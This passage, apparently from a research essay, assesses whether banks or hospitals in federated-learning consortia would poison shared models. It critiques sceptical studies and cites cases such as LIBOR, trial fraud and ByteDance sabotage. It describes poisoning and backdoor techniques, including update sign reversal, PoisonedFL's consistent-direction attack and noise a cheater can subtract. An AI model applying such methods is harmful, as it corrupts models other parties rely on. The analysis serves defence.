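All the experiments described so far begin with a participant that attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google Research, think a consortium is very unlikely to contain one. Their *Back to the Drawing Board* is the best-known sceptical assessment of poisoning. Most of it concerns phones, but one section deals with institutions. There they claim, based on experiments, that data poisoning has no effect on a cross-silo model. They also argue, without running an experiment, that model poisoning by an institution is impractical.

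### Contracts, collusion and break-ins

Shejwalkar and colleagues define a model poisoner as someone who breaks into clients' devices and alters their updates directly. For phones, they say an attacker could buy devices at about $25 each and remove their security restrictions, or pay for access to a large botnet, and might then need engineers to update the malicious code as the app changes. Drawing on surveys and on discussions at a Google workshop, they put the realistic limit at about 0.01 per cent of clients for model poisoning and 0.1 per cent for data poisoning, which requires less access.

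They give no such estimate for banks and hospitals. Their case there rests on four premises:

- Contracts bind the participants.
- Professionals maintain the participants' software.
- An attack requires either several parties willing to break their contracts together or one party willing to hack the others and risk prosecution.
- The attacker has to keep control of the systems for a long time, because model poisoning adapts to each new version of the model.

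The premises apply well to outsiders, who would have to get past a bank's security and stay unnoticed for many rounds. But an institution that decides to poison the model doesn't need to break in, because it owns the machines and employs the Org Admin who runs them. Professional maintenance doesn't restrict the people who do it. The paper's introduction defines compromised clients as those that an adversary owns or controls, which would include a dishonest institution, but its estimate of the difficulty of an attack covers only break-ins.

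A participant also has lasting control without any effort, since it belongs to the consortium throughout training. The premise is more plausible for intruders, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper contrasts model poisoning with large data breaches, which it describes as brief and able only to steal information. It cites three news stories about collections of stolen passwords, which are poor evidence of how long an intruder can stay inside a bank or what the intruder could change. In any case, one round may be enough to plant a backdoor.

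The premise about collusion conflicts with the paper's own analysis of plain averaging, in which a single client ruins the model completely by multiplying its update by a number as large as 10²⁰. Phones are fairly safe from this attack because the server rarely selects the attacker. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it picked 25 of 1,000 clients per round, so a lone attacker would take part in one round out of 40 on average. A consortium includes every institution in every round. The paper gives no technical reason why a model trained by plain averaging would survive an attack by one institution, so its conclusion depends on no institution attempting one.

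Their percentages don't carry over to consortia either. A limit of 0.1 per cent can't apply to a group of 100, where one member is already 1 per cent. They also criticise earlier studies for assuming that 20 to 50 per cent of clients are malicious. That criticism is convincing for Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, because a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. But in a consortium of five, a single malicious member is 20 per cent of the clients.

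Contracts mainly deter members who expect to be caught, and Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt that a poisoner would be. They chose to study untargeted poisoning partly because it can go unnoticed for a long time. A provider whose model reaches 78 to 82 per cent accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85. They suggest that a malicious provider could use such a drop to gain an advantage over competing services. Contracts are also less likely to deter a rogue employee, who never signed one.

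### The experiment with 50 institutions

The data poisoning simulations had 50 institutions that all took part in every round. Each institution collected data from the same number of users, such as bank customers or hospital patients, and trained honestly on everything it received. A small percentage of these users were malicious and supplied records with labels switched either by a fixed scheme or to whichever label a stand-in model rated least likely. To make the attack stronger, the simulations let each malicious user supply 100 times as much data as an average user.

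They tried two ways of distributing the malicious users. In their example, there are 50 malicious users, and each institution has room for 50 users. An even distribution puts one malicious user in every institution, while a concentrated one fills a single institution and leaves the other 49 clean. They report that poisoning had a negligible effect with either distribution, even under plain averaging. They attribute this to honest institutions outweighing the few malicious ones in the concentrated case, and to honest users outweighing the malicious ones within each institution in the even case.

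The attack was not weak, since with the numbers in the illustration, one malicious user among 50 would supply 100 parts of the institution's data against 49 from everyone else, or about two-thirds of the total. But the even version tests lying patients and customers of an honest hospital or bank. The concentrated version is closer to a test of a dishonest institution, because an institution full of malicious users computes much the same update as one that has switched all its own labels.

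The paper tested only groups of 50 institutions, in which one institution is 2 per cent of the group, although its practical range for cross-silo groups starts at two. Its explanation that many honest institutions outweigh a few bad ones applies much less to a group with four honest members.

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a useful check because it varies the number of poisoned institutions. It simulates 20 organisations that train detectors for spam text messages and Android malware using plain averaging. The poisoned organisations switch the label of every record they hold. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with the reported spread.

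| Poisoned organisations | Spam detection | Malware detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| 2 of 20 | 0.9 ± 1.8 | 0.6 ± 0.2 |
| 4 of 20 | 6.6 ± 12.1 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
| 6 of 20 | 20.0 ± 15.7 | 1.7 ± 0.1 |
| 8 of 20 | 50.2 ± 1.5 | 3.6 ± 0.4 |

The result for one organisation in 20 agrees with Shejwalkar and colleagues. At four in 20, the same share as one in five, the spam detector lost 6.6 points on average and its accuracy varied widely, while the malware detector hardly changed. In the scan study by Raggio and colleagues, a single centre with a similar share could do serious harm. Data poisoning therefore seems harmless at a share of 2 to 5 per cent, but its effect at 20 per cent depends heavily on the task.

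The experiment also leaves out backdoors, since Shejwalkar and colleagues test only untargeted poisoning. They acknowledge in their appendix that simple label switching can insert a backdoor even into a system with state-of-the-art defences. They also cite an attack on plain averaging in which a single client made the shared model misclassify one chosen sample every time. Their conclusion that data poisoning has "no impact" in cross-silo groups therefore applies only to the model's general accuracy.

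Clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters a record's content but leaves its label correct, is also missing. Checking the labels would not reveal it. The paper leaves this method to future work, as something researchers should consider if institutions inspect their users' data. But inspection only helps if the institution is honest, because a hospital that wants to poison the model can skip the inspection and use the simpler method.

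### What a defender could reply

A defender of the paper could fall back on its more cautious wording. The introduction describes model poisoning as "unlikely to play a major risk" in cross-silo systems, which is a judgement about probability. A participant that could easily poison the model might still choose not to. It would be spoiling a model it had helped to build, and its managers would probably need staff to carry out the plan and keep quiet about it. The attack would then again require several people to cooperate, this time within one organisation. This is a good reply when the attacker is the institution itself, but a weaker one when the attacker is an Org Admin who can act alone.

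The defender could add that capping the length of updates would weaken the most destructive attacks. In the phone experiments, such a cap kept the loss below one percentage point when up to 1 per cent of clients were malicious.

This reply holds only if someone has switched the cap on. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that deployed applications use only plain averaging. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 platforms and simulators, and only three of them (IBM FL, FedScope and Flower) have a robust aggregation rule such as Krum.

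Shejwalkar and colleagues were criticising earlier studies of untargeted poisoning, which typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, a fifth to a half of them malicious. They had good reason to call that unrealistic for institutions, since between 10 and 50 of them would have had to conspire or been compromised by the same intruder.

The paper's argument thus holds for attacks by outsiders and large conspiracies. But poisoning by an institution is not impractical, because one authorised administrator could do it by reversing the sign of an update. The paper gives no evidence of how often an administrator or an institution would want to do this, beyond the general observation that contracts and criminal law exist.

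### How later researchers used the claim

Some later authors dropped the qualifications. Huang and colleagues write in their survey that security may be a lesser issue in cross-silo learning, because adversaries are less likely to compromise organisations than phones. They cite "comprehensive experiments" in which poisoning had a minor impact on cross-silo learning. The description fits the 50-institution test, which covered only data poisoning. But they have just defined poisoning to include model poisoning, so a reader would conclude that the experiments covered both.

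Huang and colleagues take a less trusting view of institutions elsewhere in the same survey. Their section on incentives describes participants as strategic organisations that maximise their own benefits, and discusses how to share profits so that members will cooperate. Their section on security mentions only the danger that an adversary might control or own a participant. They do not consider whether a strategic organisation might itself gain from a worse shared model.

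Bi and colleagues define cross-silo learning as collaboration among trusted organisations, and they reason that contracts and well-protected servers rule out model poisoning there. They therefore tested model poisoning only in their cross-device simulations. Yet they also say that an attacker with full control of a client would do better to poison the model than the data. An institution has full control of its own client, so their cross-silo threat model leaves out the method a dishonest member would most likely prefer.

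Chen and colleagues defend the broader view that laboratory tests exaggerate the danger. Under their more realistic conditions, several attacks lost much of their effect or noticeably damaged the model's ordinary performance. They studied phones and similar devices, with a server that picked ten of 100 clients at random in each round. They object to studies in which an attacker takes part in several consecutive rounds, because the chance that the server picks a given client five times in a row is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. This objection does not apply to a consortium, where every member takes part in every round.

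Other researchers assume the opposite. *BadFU* (2025), a paper on backdoors that exploit requests to remove data from a trained model, treats a single compromised institution as a serious threat. It argues that a hospital specialising in certain diseases may hold a large share of the examples of those diseases, and therefore has unusual influence over how the model handles them. One hospital in 20 may supply most of what the model learns about a rare cancer, so counting members can understate an attacker's influence. *Defending the Edge* likewise treats a small group with full participation as the harder setting for a defence. The attacks by Mouri and colleagues also do not need the collusion that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered necessary.

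Researchers have used the reputation of large institutions to justify very different assumptions. *PPFPL* (2025), which proposes a cross-silo defence against data poisoning, cites it in assuming that fewer than half of the participants are malicious. Bi and colleagues assume that no participant will poison the model directly, citing trust and contracts. Neither paper supports its assumption with data on how institutions behave.

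Some attack researchers accept part of the sceptical case. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) noticed that earlier attacks partly cancel themselves out because they keep changing direction between rounds. In their attack, PoisonedFL, the malicious clients randomly choose whether to push each parameter up or down before the attack starts, then keep to that direction in every round. If the model stops moving in that direction, they infer that a defence is filtering out their updates and send smaller ones. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the attack raised the error rate under the trimmed mean from 2.1 to 88.7 per cent.

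Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their attack and earlier ones are harder to carry out in cross-silo groups. Banks and hospitals often have to pass verification before they join, which makes it harder to take over a real participant or add a fake one. They suggest that future work should identify a realistic threat model for these groups.

A hospital that passes identity verification can still employ someone who later turns against the project. A realistic threat model for a consortium should therefore include one verified member that takes part in every round and controls its own updates. PoisonedFL would suit such a member in some respects. It needs only the successive shared models, not knowledge of other participants' data or the coordinator's defence, and it worked about equally well when all clients took part in every round. By default, however, Xie and colleagues set 240 fake clients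 against 1,200 genuine ones. That is the same share as one institution in six, but they did not test a group that small.

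## What does the record of comparable misconduct show?

A short search of the web and research preprints found no publicly documented case in which a member deliberately poisoned the model of a working cross-silo consortium. In *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues say their examples from healthcare, finance and other fields include "documented incidents", but their abstract doesn't name any consortium or attacker.

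The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because few consortia have run for long enough to produce one. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 consortia of ten members had each run for two years, which makes 1,000 member-years. Even if every incident were noticed and published, having no reports would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate of up to three incidents per 1,000 member-years. If consortia noticed only one incident in five and published one in four of those, the rate could be as high as 60 per 1,000, or about one member in 17 every year.

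Consortia probably miss incidents. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) argues that developers are worse at detecting poisoning when they cannot see what happens at each site. Consortia also seem to have no general duty to publish the incidents they detect. Data breach laws mostly concern personal data, which poisoning need not expose, and a consortium that expelled a member would have little reason to announce it.

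Other fields have better records of known institutions, or their employees, corrupting a shared result.

### LIBOR

To set the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate (LIBOR), a benchmark interest rate, each bank on a small panel stated every working day the rate at which it thought it could borrow from other banks. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the quotes and averaged the rest, a robust aggregation rule called a trimmed mean. Manipulation of LIBOR and its European counterpart, EURIBOR, affected hundreds of trillions of dollars in financial products, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025).

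Suppose 16 banks submit quotes one basis point (0.01 percentage points) apart, from 3.01 to 3.16 per cent. The middle eight run from 3.05 to 3.12 and average 3.085. The bank with the sixth-lowest quote, 3.06, wants a higher rate and submits 3.20 instead. The rule discards the 3.20 quote, but 3.13, which it would otherwise have discarded, moves into the middle eight. The average rises by (313 − 306)/8 = 0.875 basis points.

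The bank would get the same result by submitting 3.13, which is well within the range of the honest quotes. Because an extreme lie gains nothing extra under this rule, a sensible manipulator tells a small one. No single bank in the example can raise the result by more than one basis point, but the banks with the fifth- and sixth-lowest quotes can raise it by two if both move their quotes to the top. Even 0.875 basis points is worth $218,750 on a contract that pays three months' interest on $10 billion.

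The room for manipulation depends on how much the honest quotes differ. If they were ten basis points apart, the same bank could shift the average by 8.75 basis points. For the same reason, a poisoner has more room when hospitals have very different patients.

Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted their bank's Libor quotes to move them up or down to suit the traders' contracts. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted low quotes to look healthier than they were. The *Wall Street Journal* drew attention to the low quotes in 2008 by comparing them with the cost of insuring the banks' debt against default. The administrator published every quote under the name of the bank that submitted it. Evidence of intent came from the emails and chat messages in which traders made their requests.

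Barclays settled first, in June 2012, and paid British and American authorities about £290 million. UBS paid about $1.5 billion that December, and Deutsche Bank paid $2.5 billion in 2015.

The cases against individuals went less well. Mishcon de Reya counts nine convictions from the investigation by Britain's Serious Fraud Office. Those convicted included Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader whom a jury found guilty in 2015, and Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays, whose case concerned EURIBOR. Hayes served five and a half years in prison, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Supreme Court quashes City traders’ fraud convictions*. The UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both men's convictions on 23 July 2025.

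The trial judges had wrongly told the juries that a submission influenced by trading interests was, as a matter of law, not an honest or genuine assessment, according to *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025) by the barristers' chambers 5SAH. The Supreme Court held that this was a question of fact for the jury. An American appeal court had already reversed the convictions of two other traders in January 2022 (UK Supreme Court, 2025). The Serious Fraud Office will not seek a retrial, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025). Mishcon de Reya report that five more convictions may be unsafe.

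The court's decision shows how hard it is to prove dishonesty when several answers would have been defensible, though it did not rule that the submissions were honest. A hospital has similar freedom when it decides which films to leave out of its training set or how to label the doubtful ones. If it always resolves the doubts in its own favour, its partners may be able to show a pattern but not fraud.

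The LIBOR scandal is strong evidence that large, regulated institutions can't be trusted just because they have reputations to lose. The banks knew one another and submitted quotes under their own names, yet they cheated for years under a robust aggregation rule. However, a trader could calculate the gain from moving the rate by a basis point, and a hospital will rarely profit so directly from a model's errors. A hospital's update is also easier to check because it comes from actual records that an auditor can inspect, while the banks' quotes were opinions about loans that often never took place.

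### Falsified records in breast cancer trials

A multi-centre clinical trial is organised much like a medical consortium, since hospitals collect data on their own patients and a coordinating centre combines the results. The main difference is that the trial's coordinating centre receives the data themselves.

Roger Poisson, a surgeon at St Luc Hospital in Montreal, was a major contributor to the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), a network of more than 450 hospitals coordinated by the University of Pittsburgh. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Sues Canadian Hospital for $500,000 for Breast Cancer Research Fraud* (1995) states that he enrolled 1,511 patients in 22 studies between 1977 and early 1991, and that 14 of the studies contained fraudulent data. Federal investigators found 115 fabrications or falsifications affecting 99 patients. All but one concerned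 eligibility. Poisson typically changed the date of a woman's biopsy or operation so that she appeared to meet the deadline for joining a study.

The Cancer Letter, an American newsletter on cancer research, describes how the fraud was discovered. In June 1990, an assistant in Pittsburgh found two copies of the same report from St Luc, one dating the surgery 19 June 1987 and the other 29 June. An audit that September found more discrepancies. In December, the project's deputy director still saw no evidence of intentional falsification, even though the hospital had sent follow-up information on two patients who had already died. He returned with two colleagues in January 1991, and they found alterations in five of 120 cases. On the third day he found two versions of another report, labelled "vrai" and "faux", French for true and false. Poisson confessed by letter in February.

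Poisson had been falsifying records for 13 years before anyone noticed. According to The Cancer Letter, the project's routine audits covered eight charts per hospital, regardless of the hospital's size. Over those years, he falsified data for 6.6 per cent of his patients. At that rate, a random sample of eight charts has a 42 per cent chance of including at least one false chart, and the auditor still has to recognise it. The chance was much lower in the early years, when he altered only a handful of cases. It would be 8 per cent if 1 per cent of charts were false. A sample of 120 charts at the 6.6 per cent rate would almost certainly include a false one.

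The US health department barred Poisson from federal funding for eight years. The Justice Department sued the hospital for $518,175, alleging that it had breached its funding agreements and failed to supervise him. The sum covered the investigation, an audit of all 1,511 patients' records, corrections to the studies and the grant money spent on the 99 patients' data. A consortium that had to retrain a poisoned model could list its losses in much the same way.

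The fraud also damaged the coordinating centre. Its head, Bernard Fisher, reported the fraud to the National Cancer Institute soon after the confession but was slow to publish a new analysis without the false data. Few people outside the institutions involved knew about the case until the *Chicago Tribune* reported it on its front page in March 1994, three years after the confession. Fisher lost his post soon afterwards. If a proven fraud in a publicly funded trial affecting thousands of patients could stay out of the news for that long, one in a private consortium could probably do so for longer.

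Poisson apparently did not want to harm his partners. In Time's *Breast Cancer*, Jacques Jolivet, another Montreal cancer specialist, attributes the falsifications to pride in enrolling many patients, winning grants and appearing on research papers. This motive could easily arise in a federated consortium, especially if members' credit or payment depends on how many records they contribute, and the harm to the model would be a side effect.

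The harm in this case was small. The project's statisticians excluded all of Poisson's patients and reached the same main conclusions, which later studies by other researchers confirmed. But the 99 patients were only 0.3 per cent of the nearly 34,000 who took part. In a consortium of five equally large hospitals, a member that falsified 6.6 per cent of its records would corrupt 1.3 per cent of the total, and one that falsified all of them would corrupt 20 per cent. Removing a bad member is also simpler in a trial, where statisticians can delete its rows and repeat the calculation. A federated learning consortium has to retrain its model without the culprit, starting from the last round it trusts.

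Audits later caught a second person in the same network. CancerNetwork reports that Thomas Philpot, a nurse and data manager at two American medical centres, falsified or fabricated follow-up data in seven reports on three patients. The project discovered the problem in 1996.

Nobody knows how common fraud at trial sites is, because audits include only the fraud they detect, but surveys of scientists give a rough idea. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Daniele Fanelli found that about 2 per cent admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once, and about 14 per cent said they knew of colleagues who had falsified data. If the 2 per cent applied independently to the lead researchers of ten hospitals, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one had done so at some point. This covers whole careers, so the chance of fraud in any one project is lower. Some respondents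 presumably didn't admit to misconduct, though, so the 2 per cent is probably too low.

Central statistical monitoring can identify suspicious sites without a visit to every site. Statisticians at the coordinating centre compare each site's averages, spread, missing values, dates and final digits with those of the other sites. Invented measurements often vary too little, favour certain digits or are dated on days when the clinic was closed.

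Poisson's kind of fraud could show up in the dates. Suppose that at most hospitals 5 per cent of patients join in the last three days before the deadline, but at one hospital 15 of 100 do. Chance alone would produce a cluster that large at about one hospital in 7,000, so in a network of 450 hospitals the cluster would justify a visit. It would not prove fraud, since the hospital might have a legitimate reason for enrolling patients late.

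The method does not carry over easily to a small consortium. Statisticians can estimate what is normal from 450 hospitals, but in a group of five, the outlier may simply be the children's hospital. The coordinator also has no patient records to compare, so it would have to examine the updates or ask each member for summary statistics, which a dishonest member could also falsify. Auditors can still visit a hospital and compare its submissions with the original charts, as they did at St Luc.

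### Sabotage at ByteDance

The closest documented case to model poisoning happened inside a single company. In 2024, Tian Keyu, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, interfered with his colleagues' training runs. He admits this, but he and the people affected disagree about nearly everything else. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), by the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技), compares the two accounts.

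Tian says he intervened by hand about five times over roughly ten days, using a program written with GPT's help that stopped or froze another intern's jobs. He says he was angry at how that intern treated others in the group, and that he had enough computing power himself. In a document that three former colleagues endorsed by name, the affected team describes four months of interference with a research project that used no more than 100 processors and a much larger effort to build a video generator. In a third account, ByteDance told its staff that the attacks took place in June and July 2024 and arose from resentment over how the team allocated resources, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026).

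According to the team's document, the sabotage was mistaken for ordinary technical trouble for a long time. When only a few machines in a large training run malfunctioned, nobody could tell whether the cause was the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. The team reran jobs on different machines but often could not reproduce the fault. The document also alleges that Tian attended the meetings where colleagues tried to find the cause.

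On 30 July 2024, a team member investigating a fault happened to notice altered data-loading code on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day, colleagues found code in Tian's personal directory that appeared designed to disrupt training, including data sampling and gradient processing.

ByteDance dismissed Tian, informed his university and two industry anti-fraud alliances, and sued him. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the company sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), an unusually large claim against an intern. The trial court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8-million-yuan claim for wrongful damage and the demand for a public apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026. By then Tian had raised nearly $30 million for a start-up that investors valued at $200 million, so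 the affair had evidently not ended his career.

Criminal courts can be much harsher. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reported in August 2026 on what it called Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. The court sentenced an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. His offence, damaging a computer information system, covers more than poisoning, so the verdict alone does not show that he meant to corrupt what a model learned.

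The ByteDance case supports the concern about rogue employees, since one person with ordinary access could disrupt a large project and, by the colleagues' account, go undetected for months. It also suggests that investigators can identify the culprit quickly once they look in the right place. But ByteDance owned every machine and could search its intern's files within a day. A consortium's coordinator has no such access to a member hospital and would have to ask the hospital to investigate its own staff. The reported effects were mainly failed or unreliable training runs, which engineers notice. They would have less reason to investigate if an insider planted a backdoor and let training run normally.

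### Intruders who stay for months

*M-Trends 2026*, a report by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, found that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in the previous reporting period. In a consortium that completes one round a day, an intruder who stayed that long could take part in 14 rounds. This is relevant to the sceptical argument about poisoning, which holds that break-ins are brief and only steal data.

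Mandiant distinguishes criminals who want an immediate effect from espionage groups and insiders who try to stay as long as possible. The second group often hides in devices at the edge of a network, where security teams have little monitoring. Mandiant's figures on how long intrusions last cover many industries and only the incidents it investigated, so they do not give a typical duration for hospitals or banks.

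Intruders entered the network of SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public hospitals, in August 2017 and remained until July 2018, when staff noticed unusual database queries. They copied the personal details of about 1.5 million patients. The government never publicly named the attackers. The privacy regulator fined SingHealth 250,000 Singapore dollars and its IT provider 750,000 for inadequate security. Sceptics could fairly point out that, despite its length, the intrusion was still a theft of data.

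The intruders at Bangladesh's central bank also altered what the institution sent to others. In February 2016, after about a year of preparation, they used the bank's own payment system to order transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York, and they modified the payment software to hide the transfers from staff. About $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. The orders appeared to come from a legitimate client with valid credentials, just as a poisoned update from a hijacked hospital server would look legitimate to the coordinator. American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer, whom they could not arrest.

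The theft became obvious once the money was missing, whereas a poisoned model might keep working well enough that nobody investigated. But thieves this skilled were after $1 billion, and few medical models would offer them anything comparable. The case shows that an intruder can take over an institution's outgoing messages, but it doesn't show who would do so to spoil a shared model.

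## When would a participant gain from poisoning its partners?

A participant that poisons a shared model damages a model it hoped to use, so it needs a reason to expect a net gain. Researchers disagree about whether a rational institution could have such a reason. MELLODDY, a project in which ten drug companies trained models together, concluded that a participant would not gain from poisoning. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2023) concluded that competitors have a strong incentive to send false updates unless the rules penalise them for it.

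### MELLODDY's argument

The companies in MELLODDY wanted better predictions of how small molecules behave in laboratory tests. In the project's risk analysis, Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022, *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*) reason that falsifying training data can reduce the culprit's accuracy more than its partners'. They conclude that there is "no real incentive for active attacks", including backdoors, if the attacker also needs a good model. The rest of the analysis considers only honest-but-curious participants.

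Their evidence comes from *Together or Alone* (Pejó, Tang and Biczók, 2017), a privacy paper they cite in its 2019 version. It studies two organisations that train a film recommender together. Each can protect its users by deleting some of their ratings or adding random noise to them. The researchers split the users in a set of about a million MovieLens ratings equally between the organisations and varied the protection on both sides. An organisation's accuracy on its own users depended more on its own protection than on its partner's. Results were similar with ten million Netflix ratings. Pejó and colleagues infer that a company that tried to undermine a competitor by altering its own data would hurt itself more.

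This is weak support for ruling out poisoning. The organisations in the study gain nothing from a partner's errors, and Pejó and colleagues leave competing companies to future work. Deleting ratings and adding random noise are also much cruder than a designed attack. Each organisation trains the private part of its recommender, which describes its own users, on the same degraded ratings. This probably explains some of the extra harm to itself, and a deliberate poisoner could avoid that harm by training the private part on the true ratings. The argument doesn't cover backdoors, because a successful backdoor hardly changes anyone's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

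### A cheater with a clean copy

Dorner and colleagues begin with a simpler task than training a model. Each of K participants has a noisy estimate of the same unknown quantity μ and sends it to a server, which returns the average. If participant i ends up with the estimate θ_i, its reward is

R_i = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} ‖θ_j − μ‖² − λ_i × ‖θ_i − μ‖²

The first term is the partners' average squared error, so the participant benefits when they do badly. The second is the participant's own squared error, multiplied by a weight λ_i for how much it cares about its own accuracy. A participant with λ_i = 1 cares equally about its own error and its partners' average error, while one with λ_i = 10 cares ten times as much about its own.

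A participant can cheat without making its own result worse, however high its λ, because it knows exactly what noise it added to its message. When the average comes back, it subtracts its noise divided by K and recovers the result that honest reporting would have given.

Suppose five participants each have an estimate with an error variance of 1. Honest averaging reduces the variance to 1/5, or 0.2. If one participant adds random noise with a variance of 25 to its estimate, a fifth of that noise enters the average and adds 25/5² = 1 to the variance. Its partners' error variance becomes 1.2, which is worse than the 1 they would have had working alone. The cheater can subtract its share of the noise from the average, so its own error variance stays at 0.2. If its reward is its partners' error variance minus λ times its own, cheating raises the reward by 1 whether λ is 1 (from 0 to 1) or 10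 (from −1.8 to −0.8).

In a group of 50, the same noise adds only 25/50² = 0.01. The partners can also protect themselves by mixing the average with their own estimate. The table uses Dorner and colleagues' error formula and assumes that participants who mix know how much noise to expect and choose the best proportions.

| Error variance of an honest partner, or of everyone if all cheat | 5 participants | 50 participants |
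|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| One cheater, partners use the plain average | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| One cheater, partners mix in their own estimates | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| All cheat, and all mix in their own estimates | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Working alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If all five cheat, they lose most of the benefit of collaboration, but each still has a reason to cheat because its own noise harms only the others. Dorner and colleagues prove that without a limit on the noise, the game has no equilibrium with finite noise. As long as any participant gives the average some weight, another gains by distorting it further.

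If the cheater cannot remove its noise and has to use the same average as everyone else, its own error in the group of five also rises by 1, and its reward changes by 1 − λ. It gains only if λ is below 1, meaning that it cares more about its partners' errors than its own. MELLODDY's argument applies to this case.

### Many rounds of training

In federated learning, the cheater can't subtract all its noise at the end, because its false update in round 1 distorts the shared model from which its partners compute their round 2 updates. The cheater doesn't know what they would have sent from the correct model. In the multi-round game of Dorner and colleagues, it can therefore subtract only the noise it added in the final round.

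Noise from earlier rounds also affects the cheater, although later honest updates may correct some of it. A cheater that wants to keep its own model intact would do best to wait until the last round. A consortium can guard against this by testing the final model against the previous one before anyone adopts it, or by not announcing which round will be the last.

A poisoner can more easily keep a clean model for itself when participants exchange models directly, without a central server, because it can send good models to its allies and bad ones to everyone else. Jia, Fang and Gong (2023), in *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning*, found that when 30 per cent of participants colluded in this way, their models were at least 11 per cent more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the other participants' models.

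### Making participants pay for unusual updates

Dorner and colleagues propose a system of side payments. If participant i sends the message m_i and the average of all messages is m̄, it pays

C × ‖m_i − m̄‖² − (C/(K − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} ‖m_j − m̄‖²

Each participant pays a charge for being far from the average and receives a share of the charges that others pay. The payments add up to zero, so the coordinator makes no profit. In the basic model, an honest participant among honest partners can expect to pay nothing on balance.

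In the example with five participants, the cheater's noise increases its own expected squared distance from the average by 16 and that of each partner by 1. The cheater therefore expects to pay 15C to gain 1, so cheating becomes unprofitable once C exceeds 1/15. With K participants, C must exceed 1/((K − 1)² − 1), which is only 1/2,400 for a group of 50. The calculation assumes that participants can put a monetary value on accuracy and on their rivals' errors.

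Dorner and colleagues also offer a version without money, in which the server adds noise to the result it returns to any participant whose message looks suspicious. This deters only participants that need the result. In an earlier version of the paper, they overlooked participants that rely entirely on their own data and so lose nothing when the server sends them noise. They found this gap while using a language model to formalise their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, and added the missing condition.

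They tested the payments on FeMNIST, which contains characters handwritten by 3,597 people, and on Twitter messages labelled by sentiment. Each writer or Twitter user was a participant, and three randomly chosen participants contributed to each of 10,650 training steps. When no participant cheated, the models reached 86 per cent accuracy on FeMNIST and 68 per cent on Twitter. A third of the participants then added noise to their updates.

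On FeMNIST, noise at level 9 raised the model's loss by 0.042, and a payment constant of C = 0.00005 was enough to make adding it unprofitable. Even when C was four times as high, 90 per cent of honest participants paid less than 0.006 over the whole training. The Twitter model was more sensitive and needed larger payments, because noise at level 5 raised its loss by 0.079. At the highest setting, C = 0.002, 90 per cent of honest participants paid no more than about 0.034. Replacing the average with the median did not remove the incentive to cheat on FeMNIST, because cheaters could do the same damage by adding more noise, but the payments still removed it.

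The experiments show that payments can outweigh a desire to do harm. They don't show that a cheater can keep a good neural network while its partners get a bad one, because they count any rise in the shared model's loss as a gain for the cheater and ignore the cheater's own accuracy. They also select three participants at random for each step, which is closer to training on phones than to training in a consortium.

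A real consortium might struggle to agree on such payments. A children's hospital whose updates differ from those of general hospitals could have to pay in every round even though it is honest, and Dorner and colleagues recognise that members with unusual data might stay away. A large enough group of colluding members could pay less by moving the average towards their own updates. The coordinator also needs to know how far each update is from the average, but secure aggregation would hide this.

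*A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) adds a lightweight verification step designed to make data poisoning unprofitable. In its tests on simple image sets, the model stayed accurate even when half the participants were malicious. The paper leaves backdoor attacks to future work.

### What a rival's loss is worth

Dorner and colleagues assume that a participant gains from its partners' errors. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, use a standard economic model to derive how better machine learning models affect profits. In their example, a few taxi firms in a city use machine learning to schedule drivers. A better model reduces a firm's costs but may also reduce its rivals' costs. They find that collaboration becomes more attractive when the firms' products are less alike and when the learning task is harder.

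Their model can also be used to estimate when sabotage pays. Let γ measure how similar the products are, from 0 for unrelated products to nearly 1 for almost identical ones. If K firms compete by choosing how much to produce, firm i's profit is the square of its output, which is

q_i = [2 − γ − (2 + γ(K − 2))c_i + γ × Σ_{j≠i} c_j] / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(K − 1))]

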